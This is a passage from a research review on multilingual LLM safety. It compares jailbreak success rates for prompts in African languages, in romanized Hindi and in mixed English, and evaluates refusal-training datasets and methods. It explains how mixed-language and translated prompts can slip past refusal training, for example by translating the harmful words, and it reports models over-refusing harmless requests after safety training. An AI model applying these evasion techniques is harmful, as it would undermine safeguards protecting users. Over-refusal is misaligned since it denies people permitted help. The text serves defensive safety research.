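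This check is much better than BanglaShield's, but it relies on one speaker's judgment for each language. The paper doesn't report how many drafts the speakers changed, and no second speaker rated the results.

### Attack success in three versions

GPT-4.1 sorted the replies into jailbreaks, refusals and deflections (off-topic or incomplete replies). These are the jailbreak rates for the seven models with figures for all three versions, averaged over the six languages:

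| Model | English | African language only | Mixed with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 25.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.3% | 12.9% | 10.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 23.6% | 17.2% | 16.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7% | 28.9% | 21.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.8% | 12.0% | 11.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.3% | 22.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 22.2% | 18.5% | 19.2% |

Adding English lowered the rate in six of the seven models. Each average covers about 2,000 replies, so a change of a point or two could be chance, but Claude Haiku's fall of 7.3 points is too large for that. Its deflections also fell, from 29% to 14%, while its refusals rose from 42% to about 65%. GPT-4o's refusals rose from about 53% to 63%. The English words seem to have helped these models understand the requests and therefore refuse them more often.

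The English column is a less reliable baseline because the team had discarded prompts that GPT-5.2 refused easily, leaving only those that had already got past a strong model. This selection probably raises the English rates, especially for GPT-5.2. The comparison between the last two columns is fairer, since the filter favoured neither version.

Gemini 3.1 is an exception. Its jailbreak rate rose from 2.7% to 26.8% when the prompts were mixed, while its deflections fell from about 60% to 9%. Better comprehension of the mixed prompts could explain this, but the model also deflected 21.9% of English prompts across the benchmark, and it surely understands English. Some of those deflections may have been incomplete answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deflections instead rose by 24 points with mixing.

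The judge's labels are also in doubt. GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority of three native speakers on only 65.1% of 1,500 replies to prompts in a single African language, and the paper reports no such check for mixed prompts. It also has no harmless mixed prompts, so the mixing rather than the harm could have caused some of the extra refusals. This is plausible because GPT-4o refused 45% of the benchmark's harmless English prompts, which closely resemble harmful ones.

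Natural mixing may have been a weak attack because it often left the harmful words in English. The one mixed prompt that the paper prints is a Yoruba request about forging exam results, with "forge" and "result" both in English. Minionese, by contrast, always translated the harmful words. If bilingual speakers tend to use English for institutions, technology and official documents, many of their harmful requests will keep the most revealing words in the language where refusal training is strongest, though an attacker can avoid this by translating those words.

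### Three ways to mix one sentence

Here is the handwriting question from earlier, as each of three methods might produce it. The first two versions are invented to show typical faults.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| A language model merges parallel sentences | परीक्षा से पूर्व मैं अपनी handwriting कैसे improve करूँ? |
| A program replaces aligned words | परीक्षा से before मैं my लिखावट कैसे improve? |
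| A bilingual speaker writes or corrects it | Exam se pehle main apni handwriting kaise improve karun? |

A model can generate mixed text by merging parallel sentences, which give the same request in two languages. The developer can then fix the meaning and the choice of languages in advance. CSRT's generator worked this way. The parallel text helps: Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, found that even leading models struggled to mix words well when given a sentence in only one language. But the developer has little control over which words switch, and the model may choose a script or tone that people wouldn't use. The example is grammatical, but it uses Devanagari and the formal word "पूर्व" for "before".

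A model can also refuse to generate mixed text. When Winata and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to rewrite a harmless question about a linguist's wife in mixed Urdu and English, one output was a refusal, in romanized Urdu, to identify a private individual. Harmful seed prompts would presumably cause more refusals. The *TukaBench* team avoided commercial models for its Yoruba translations partly because those models often refused sensitive prompts.

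A program that replaces aligned words can control exactly how many it changes and record each one, so researchers can test whether heavier mixing lowers accuracy more. Kabir and colleagues did this with BanglaShield's prompts and found that the amount of mixing made almost no difference. The language models' accuracy was 1.5 to 2.0 points lower than in Bangla script, whether the program had replaced under 38% of the words or over 46%.

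This method breaks grammar and sometimes changes the meaning. In the example, "improve" is missing its Hindi helper verb, and "से before" combines halves of two different phrases. Alignment errors can cause worse problems, as when BanglaShield's program replaced "help" with "for". The method also leaves the remaining words in their original script, so it can't produce the last row of the table without a separate romanization step.

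Bilingual speakers who write or correct prompts can judge whether anyone would write a given sentence and whether it keeps the original request. They can also use the script and spelling of ordinary messages. But they can't easily keep the amount of mixing constant, and if each language has only one writer, the dataset may reflect that person's habits. Correction also leaves traces of the draft, because a speaker who finds a sentence acceptable has no reason to replace it with what they would have typed themselves.

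### Native speakers rate GPT-5.2

Winata and colleagues measured how natural a recent model's mixed text sounds. They gave GPT-5.2 English quiz questions and four different instructions for mixing in another language. Annotators, nearly all native speakers, rated 100 questions per language from 1 to 5, both for naturalness and for accuracy to the original. The averages over 12 languages, four of them in two scripts, were:

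| Instruction to GPT-5.2 | Naturalness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Switch words at random | 3.53 | 4.27 |
| Switch naturally | 3.68 | 4.22 |
| Keep English grammar | 2.99 | 3.98 |
| Keep the other language's grammar | 3.88 | 4.45 |

The grammar of the sentence greatly affected how natural it sounded. With English grammar, GPT-5.2 produced phrases such as "the kibbutz that Simon Le Bon ne 1978 mein live kiya tha on", in which a Hindi clause sits between an English opening and a stranded "on". The annotator gave the full sentence 1 for naturalness, and gave 5 to a version with Hindi grammar throughout.

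Results also varied widely by language. Under the best instruction, Hindi-English in Devanagari averaged 4.93, French-English averaged 3.22, and English mixed with Toba Batak, a language of Indonesia, averaged 2.70. The French annotators noticed that the model often switched single articles, prepositions or pronouns, which bilingual people rarely do. Most languages had only one annotator, so small differences between their scores mean little.

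A model can raise its naturalness score by hardly mixing languages, so a high score doesn't guarantee realistic mixing. Keeping the other language's grammar usually produced fewer switches between languages, and one sentence that scored 5 is entirely Spanish except for the names of a song and a music chart.

The Hindi scores have a similar problem. Devanagari text scored higher than romanized text (4.93 against 4.54), even though the annotator noted that people mostly write casual Hindi-English in Latin letters, which the model often didn't use. The annotator also found many outputs more polished than the English originals. For Bengali, the complaint was bookish phrasing that people wouldn't use in speech or ordinary writing. The romanized Bengali also spelled some English words phonetically, such as "sarjon" for "surgeon".

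These faults matter in safety data even when the meaning is right, because training a filter on polished Devanagari does little to prepare it for hurried messages in Latin letters.

Automatic checks may not catch the faults. *Code-switching Speech Recognition Under the Lens* (2025) compared human and language-model ratings of mixed sentences generated from Mandarin, and found that the model's ratings were too high. Mazumder and Anil report that filtering out poor sentences improves training data, but that existing metrics are unreliable on mixed text. A developer who uses one language model to write the attacks and another to screen them could therefore keep many that no bilingual person would write.

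### Does unnatural text still teach?

Unnatural text may still be useful for training, though an early result suggested that it helps less than real text. *BERTologiCoMix* (2021), by Santy, Srinivasan and Choudhury, compared word replacement, mixing under grammatical rules, and real mixed text as training data for multilingual BERT, an early model used mainly for classification. Both synthetic kinds improved performance less than real text did, according to Kabir and colleagues, who point out that their own method resembles simple word replacement.

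Synthetic text is less useful than real text, but it can still help, especially when real text is scarce. Mazumder and Anil describe a 2018 experiment in which a language model learned from rule-based synthetic text before real mixed text. This improved the model about as much as doubling the amount of real text would have. They also cite a 2020 study in which replacing words with dictionary translations during fine-tuning improved transfer to other languages on five tasks. But crude replacement hurt tasks where grammar matters, such as labelling parts of speech, until later researchers chose replacements that fitted the context.

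The strongest recent case for synthetic mixing comes from pretraining, when a model learns language from a huge body of text. Wang and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 60 billion English tokens and only 600 million Chinese ones. They first replaced every document containing natural code-switching with one that had none. Average accuracy on two Chinese tests fell to 32.8%, compared with 37.9% for a control model that had the same number of other documents replaced. Natural mixing had evidently helped the model apply what it learned in English to Chinese.

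They then added synthetic mixing. GPT-4o-mini merged parallel sentences, and a smaller model learned from the results to mix text without needing a translation. These are the average scores on a broader set of Chinese tests:

| Added to the original data | New Chinese tokens | Accuracy in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 41.4% |
| More ordinary Chinese documents | 2 billion | 43.0% |
| English documents with some words replaced | 100 million | 43.1% |
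| English documents with words or sentences replaced | 2 billion | 45.7% |

Synthetic mixing thus matched ordinary Chinese text with one-twentieth as many new Chinese tokens. But the model trained on the most successful mixture predicted Chinese Wikipedia text worse than the one trained on 2 billion tokens of ordinary Chinese (perplexity of 34.1 against 29.0).

The gains were smaller for Bengali. On multiple-choice tests where guessing would score about 25%, accuracy rose from 28.0% to 30.3% with synthetic mixing and to 29.6% with ordinary Bengali. The researchers partly blame the poor quality of the generated text.

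None of this overturns Wang and colleagues' 2021 result. They compared synthetic mixing against more Chinese text, not against an equal amount of natural mixing, and tested the models on one language at a time. Their results show that synthetic mixing can connect two languages inside a model, which Rooryck and colleagues also found with much smaller models, but not that a model trained this way can handle bilingual people's messages.

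*Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs* goes further and argues that slight unnaturalness may be an advantage. When a generated sentence gives the same word in both languages, the repetition could teach the model that the two words mean the same thing. The pretraining experiments offer some evidence against this, since adding a Chinese translation in parentheses after a word or sentence in English documents helped less than replacing the original outright. But a translation in parentheses is not quite the same as a repeated word in running text, so the idea remains open.

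Errors in the data also do more harm in safety training than in pretraining. Losing a word from one of millions of web documents adds a little noise, but training on an attack that has lost its harmful word, as one of BanglaShield's did, teaches the model to refuse a harmless sentence. As of October 2026, Mazumder and Anil had found no study that varied the quality of generated mixed text under controlled conditions and measured the effect on a trained model. It is therefore unknown how natural synthetic attacks need to be.

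### When real bilingual speakers use the model

Generated attacks need harmless mixed-language messages alongside them, as with PolyGuard and MrGuard, and the source of those messages matters. If the attacks come from a generator that writes bookish Devanagari and the harmless messages come from real chats in Latin letters, the model could tell the two apart by style alone. It would then score well on a test made the same way but still let through a harmful request typed casually in Latin letters.

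Developers can reduce that risk by generating harmless and harmful prompts with the same method, so that its quirks appear under both labels. They would still need people's own writing for the test. Speakers in *TukaBench* received $0.40 for each mixed prompt they checked or rewrote, so all 2,058 prompts in six languages would have cost about $820, on top of the translations. Harmless counterparts at the same rate would cost little compared with training a model.

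Such a test would measure how well the model serves ordinary bilingual users. Measuring resistance to attackers requires a separate test, such as CSRT. A developer should report the two results separately, because a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

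## MSafeTemp and RefusEU: training the model itself to refuse

BanglaShield's experiment compared filters, whereas refusal training changes the chat model itself. Two 2026 datasets test how far refusals learned in some languages carry over to others. MSafeTemp tests models in 60 languages, 16 of them absent from its training data, and RefusEU covers 12 European languages. Neither lists mixed-language or romanized text among its prompt types, so their results are only indirect evidence about such text.

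### Templates with slots

Language models often refuse to translate or reword harmful prompts, which makes translated safety data hard to produce in bulk. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, got around this by removing the harmful words first. A language model finds the short phrases that make a prompt harmful and replaces each with a labelled slot. It then translates the remaining template and refills the slots in the new language. With a harmless request, the steps look like this:

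| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| English seed prompt | How can I improve my handwriting before the exam? |
| English template | How can I improve my SKILL before the EVENT? |
| Hindi template | EVENT से पहले मैं अपनी SKILL कैसे सुधारूँ? |
| Refilled prompt | साक्षात्कार से पहले मैं अपना उच्चारण कैसे सुधारूँ? |

The last row means "How do I improve my pronunciation before the interview?" The Hindi for "my" has changed from अपनी to अपना because the word for pronunciation is masculine. Inserting words without changing the rest of the sentence would cause many agreement errors, so the model writes out each refilled prompt in full.

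The training material comes from 2,500 harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, the English collection that PolyGuard's developers also translated. Each prompt has up to three templates (a main one and two paraphrases) in each of 44 languages, and each template gets up to five harmful fillings. Templates also get harmless fillings, so harmful and harmless prompts share the same wording around the slots. A smaller set uses local groups, events and institutions. In total there are about 1.8 million prompts, including those made from 500 seed prompts that the researchers kept for testing. A second test set, built from 200 HarmBench requests, covers 60 languages.

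Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers made 600 judgments on samples in 11 languages. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because they still found a softened or fictional request harmful. Some apparent over-refusals may therefore be reasonable.

The fillings also matter for testing because a model often failed on only some of a template's fillings. Testing one filling per template missed roughly half of the templates that could produce an unsafe answer. A test with only one mixed-language version of each request could miss failures in the same way.

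### Fine-tuning, then preference training

Neuwinger and colleagues trained several open models in two stages. In the first, they fine-tuned each model on refusals of harmful prompts, answers to harmless ones, and a large amount of general instruction data. The second stage used DPO, the method of preference tuning that Zhao and colleagues had compared with MPO. For a prompt x with a preferred answer c and a rejected answer r, the DPO loss is

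−log σ( β [ log (π(c | x) / π₀(c | x)) − log (π(r | x) / π₀(r | x)) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed copy from the start of the stage, β is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour c over r more strongly than the copy does. The researchers added a small term that keeps c likely in absolute terms.

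The answers came mostly from the model itself. For a harmful prompt, c was a refusal and r an unsafe answer. For a harmless prompt, c was a helpful answer and r a refusal. After fine-tuning, the open model Apertus complied with so few harmful prompts that 53,184 of its 58,272 pairs were for harmless ones. The second stage therefore mainly taught Apertus not to refuse harmless prompts.

Llama 3.1 8B's average attack success rate on MultiJail prompts in nine non-English languages fell from 3.3% before training to 1.2% after fine-tuning and 0.9% after preference training. Unsafe answers fell from about 94 to 26 out of 2,835. The training data included all of these languages except Javanese.

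These rates are far below those in other papers. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 34.92% for the same model on MultiJail before training, averaged over English and four other languages. The difference may come from how irrelevant answers are counted. Zhao and colleagues, who reported the same high Korean, Bengali and Swahili rates that Miao and colleagues list, counted an irrelevant answer as a successful attack. A lenient judge is an unlikely explanation, because Neuwinger and colleagues found their judge stricter than two others on a sample of 5,000 answers.

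This may weaken the earlier finding that translated data alone protected Llama 3.1 against CSRT's mixed prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues ran MultiJail on a published Llama 3.1 model trained with MPO, and its rate was 3.9%, slightly higher than the 3.3% without MPO. If MPO prevented few harmful answers on MultiJail, much of its improvement on CSRT may also have come from irrelevant answers turning into refusals. That would still be better behaviour, but it would be weaker evidence that translated data stops attacks the model understands. Scoring the CSRT answers with the newer judge would show whether this happened.

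### Languages left out of training

Sixteen of the HarmBench test languages do not appear in MSafeTemp's training data. After both stages of training, attack success had fallen almost as far in these languages as in the others:

| Model | Trained languages | Languages left out |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |

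Many of the missing languages have close relatives in the training data, such as Croatian for Bosnian and Portuguese for Galician. Transfer was less reliable without a close relative. The rate for Zulu fell from 26.9% to 6.4% on Llama, but only from 12.4% to 9.7% on Apertus. Basque has no known relatives, yet its rate fell from 29.2% to 1.5% on Llama.

Urdu is the most interesting case for romanization. Everyday spoken Urdu and Hindi are largely the same language, but Urdu is written in a form of the Arabic script. The training data contained no Urdu, but it did contain Hindi in Devanagari, and Arabic and Persian in scripts related to Urdu's. Llama's rate in Urdu still fell from 22.8% to 1.5%. Romanized Hindi would similarly combine a familiar language with a familiar script.

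The comparison has limits because Urdu has a standard spelling and plenty of published text, while romanized Hindi has no fixed spelling. BanglaShield's filter hardly transferred between scripts, but it was a much smaller model, so its failure doesn't show that a chat model would fail too. Running the existing MSafeTemp models on romanized Hindi prompts would test this with little work.

Miao and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the transfer. They found connections between neurons that are important for refusing harmful prompts, and some of these connections are shared between English and other languages. When they replaced the activity of the shared neurons in Llama 3.1 with its average on harmless prompts, attack success on translated AdvBench prompts rose from 31.4% to 52.7%. With the same number of random neurons, it was 31.2%.

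They then trained only the parameters connected with these pathways, less than 1% of the total. On Gemma 2 9B, the average MultiJail rate fell from 12.32% to 2.29%, compared with 11.17% after ordinary fine-tuning. Each MultiJail prompt used only one language. If English words in a Hindi sentence also activate the shared neurons, training those neurons could help with mixed prompts, but that is a guess.

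### Is training in English enough?

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested whether refusals learned in one language are enough. For RefusEU, language models wrote harmful questions directly in each of the 12 languages instead of translating them from English. Each question was paired with a refusal as the preferred answer and a compliant answer as the rejected one.

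The researchers started from two Llama models whose refusal direction someone had already removed, so the models complied with most of the harmful prompts. They then applied DPO with different selections of languages. These are the average attack success rates over all 12 languages:

| Training languages | Pairs | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.38% | 67.93% |
| English | 2,889 | 2.52% | 5.12% |
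| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.20% | 2.89% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.13% | 2.01% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 3.52% | 0.47% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is insufficient. The larger model's results support this. English-only training left a rate of 19.80% in Slovenian and 13.54% in Slovak, while training on all 12 languages reduced these to 1.47% and 0.71%. But for the smaller model, English alone worked better than all 12 languages, although they call the 12-language version the safest for both models.

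Training on all 12 languages also used 12 times as many pairs as training on English alone, so the larger model's gain could come partly from more examples rather than more languages. A fair test would use the same total number of pairs in each case.

A second experiment avoids this problem by training the smaller model on one language at a time, with the same number of pairs. Training on English gave the best average, 2.52%, while training on Latvian left an average of 20.8% and a rate of 35% in English. Refusals spread much better from English than from a language with little training text, as was also true of the refusal directions in Wang and colleagues' and Ivanova's experiments. But restoring removed refusals may be easier than teaching them in a language where the model never refused reliably.

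As a side effect, English training also reduced the smaller model's share of answers in the language of the question by nearly 40 percentage points for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English still prevents harm, but it is less useful to someone who doesn't read English.

### English names in translated prompts

Translated training data contains some English by accident. A Hindi translator would normally leave the name of a database program in Latin letters, so a prompt like "परीक्षा से पहले मैं PostgreSQL कैसे सीखूँ?" ("How do I learn PostgreSQL before the exam?") is technically already mixed-language.

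In the MSafeTemp prompts built from WildGuardMix, the drug name MDMA is spelled the same in 43 of the 44 languages, and "ransomware" in 36. But MDMA fills only 0.06% of the harmful slots, and the ten most frequent fillings, half of them first names, together account for less than 0.5%.

Such names give a model little practice with ordinary code-switching. It can learn from them that a foreign name can appear in a Hindi sentence, but not that a Hindi speaker may write "handwriting" for लिखावट or combine "improve" with a Hindi helper verb. The Hindi words are also still in Devanagari, so the model learns nothing about romanized Hindi.

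Both datasets also have checks that tend to keep mixed text out. A judge model checks each MSafeTemp translation for consistent use of the target language, and RefusEU uses a language identifier to discard questions in the wrong language. A sentence with one English noun would probably pass, but a heavily mixed one might not. RefusEU's ten attack styles include slang, dialect and misspelling, which may bring in a few English words, but none requires mixing languages. Its 12 languages all normally use Latin letters, so romanization doesn't arise.

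A developer could use MSafeTemp's slots to produce mixed-language prompts deliberately, by keeping the Hindi template and asking for English fillings, or the reverse. The same method would work for both harmful and harmless versions. It would also let the developer test whether it matters which words are in English, which Minionese's design does not allow.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Refusal training can make a model refuse too much, and MSafeTemp's harmless twins measure this directly. The table gives the results before training, after fine-tuning and after preference training:

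| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% |
| Harmless twins refused, English | 6.4% → 6.4% → 5.8% | 10.3% → 10.3% → 10.1% |
| Harmless twins refused, other languages | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% |
| School maths answered correctly | 84.0% → 67.9% → 68.5% | 83.0% → 75.6% → 76.2% |

An English-only test would have missed the problem in both models. Olmo's over-refusal stayed at about 10% in English but rose sevenfold in the other languages, even though the training data included harmless prompts in most of them. Perhaps Olmo is worse at telling harmful prompts from their harmless twins in its weaker languages. If so, mixed-language text could also cause over-refusal.

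Preference training removed most of Llama's extra refusals but only some of Olmo's. The amount of over-refusal also depends on what counts as a refusal. When Neuwinger and colleagues checked a sample of answers from Llama and Apertus and counted only full refusals, most of the over-refusal caused by fine-tuning disappeared. The models had mostly given partial or hedged answers, which are less of a nuisance than full refusals.

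Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured the benefit of training on harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. They took 5,000 harmful jailbreak prompts and had Llama 3 8B answer each one 64 times. A prompt's difficulty was the share of its answers that at least two of three judge models labeled harmful, so a prompt with 16 harmful answers had a difficulty of 25%.

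For training, they kept the 2,388 prompts that produced both harmful and non-harmful answers. They fine-tuned the model on either the hardest half or a random half of these, pairing each prompt with one of the model's own non-harmful answers. In other runs, they added an equal number of harmless prompts with a similar role-play or hypothetical framing, paired with answers that were not refusals.

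| Training data | Attack success | Harmless jailbreak-like prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| Harmful prompts only | 2.1–3.1% | 74–84% | 32–36% |
| Equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts | 5.1–7.9% | 30–51% | 14–17% |

The ranges cover both ways of choosing the harmful prompts and, in the third column, two test sets. Training only on attacks made the model refuse most prompts that looked like jailbreaks, whatever they asked for. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data reversed much of this effect but raised attack success by 3.0 to 4.8 percentage points. Refusals stayed above their original level even with as many lookalikes as attacks. A 3-billion-parameter model fared worse, with refusals of the lookalikes falling from 90–94% to 52–72%.

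The study did not involve mixed languages, but the same thing could happen with them. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 mixed-language attacks to safety data that contains no other mixed-language text. The model could then fit all 1,000 examples by refusing every mixed-language prompt. If the data also included 1,000 harmless mixed-language prompts, that rule would be wrong for half the mixed-language prompts, so the model would have to base its refusals on the request itself.

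Neuwinger and colleagues had a similar problem. Almost all the short, direct requests in their data were paired with refusals, so they added 25,103 short, harmless ones with ordinary answers. Harmless mixed-language prompts belong in the training data for the same reason.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang's method accepts any answer that the judges don't label harmful. With mixed-language prompts, those answers could include confused replies like Tiny Aya's, and the model would then learn to give more of them. A developer who adapted the method would also have to check that each answer to a harmful prompt is a refusal and that each answer to a harmless one is relevant.

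### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it already responds to a clean one. For mixed-language text, the clean prompt could be "How can I improve my handwriting before the exam?" and the altered one "Exam se pehle main apni handwriting kaise improve karun?"

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, describe three versions of the method:

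- In the first, the model answers the clean prompt, and the developer fine-tunes it to give the same answer to the altered one.
- Another version matches the model's internal activations on tokens that both prompts contain. It would be hard to use with Hindi in Devanagari and in Latin letters, which have almost no tokens in common.
- In their own version, the model answers the altered prompt, and a fixed copy of the original model scores that answer as a response to the clean prompt.

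The third version compares two probabilities for each token yₜ of the answer:

δₜ = log π(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, altered prompt) − log π₀(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, clean prompt)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the fixed copy. Suppose the model responds to a mixed-language attack by beginning with "Sure", which it gives a probability of 0.60. Given the English version of the request, the copy gives "Sure" a probability of only 0.02. Then δ is log(0.60/0.02), or about 3.4, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If the model instead begins a refusal with a word that it gives a probability of 0.30 and the copy gives 0.90, δ is about −1.1 and training makes that word more likely.

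Han and colleagues trained models on 100 harmful requests paired with jailbreak versions. On new requests, the models resisted nearly 99% of attacks, even from an attacker model trained specifically against them. The researchers also used the method to make models less likely to agree with a user's mistaken opinion and more likely to mention relevant safety facts. In all three tasks, the paired prompts differ by added or removed content or a new framing, but not by language or script.

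MPO already applies a related idea to whole translations and could naturally be extended to mixed prompts. Harmless pairs would also discourage over-refusal, because the fixed copy would normally answer the clean version and give a refusal a low score.

However, the method would pass on any mistakes the model makes with the clean prompt. It also requires both prompts to mean the same thing. A pair with a word-replacement error like BanglaShield's would teach the model to answer a question the user hadn't asked.

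Pairing English prompts with Hindi-English ones could also teach the model to answer Hindi speakers in English, because models normally answer English prompts in English. Using clean Hindi prompts instead would avoid this, but that only works if the model already refuses harmful requests reliably in Hindi. If it doesn't, the developer could first train it on translated safety data and then use consistency training to extend the refusals to mixed text.
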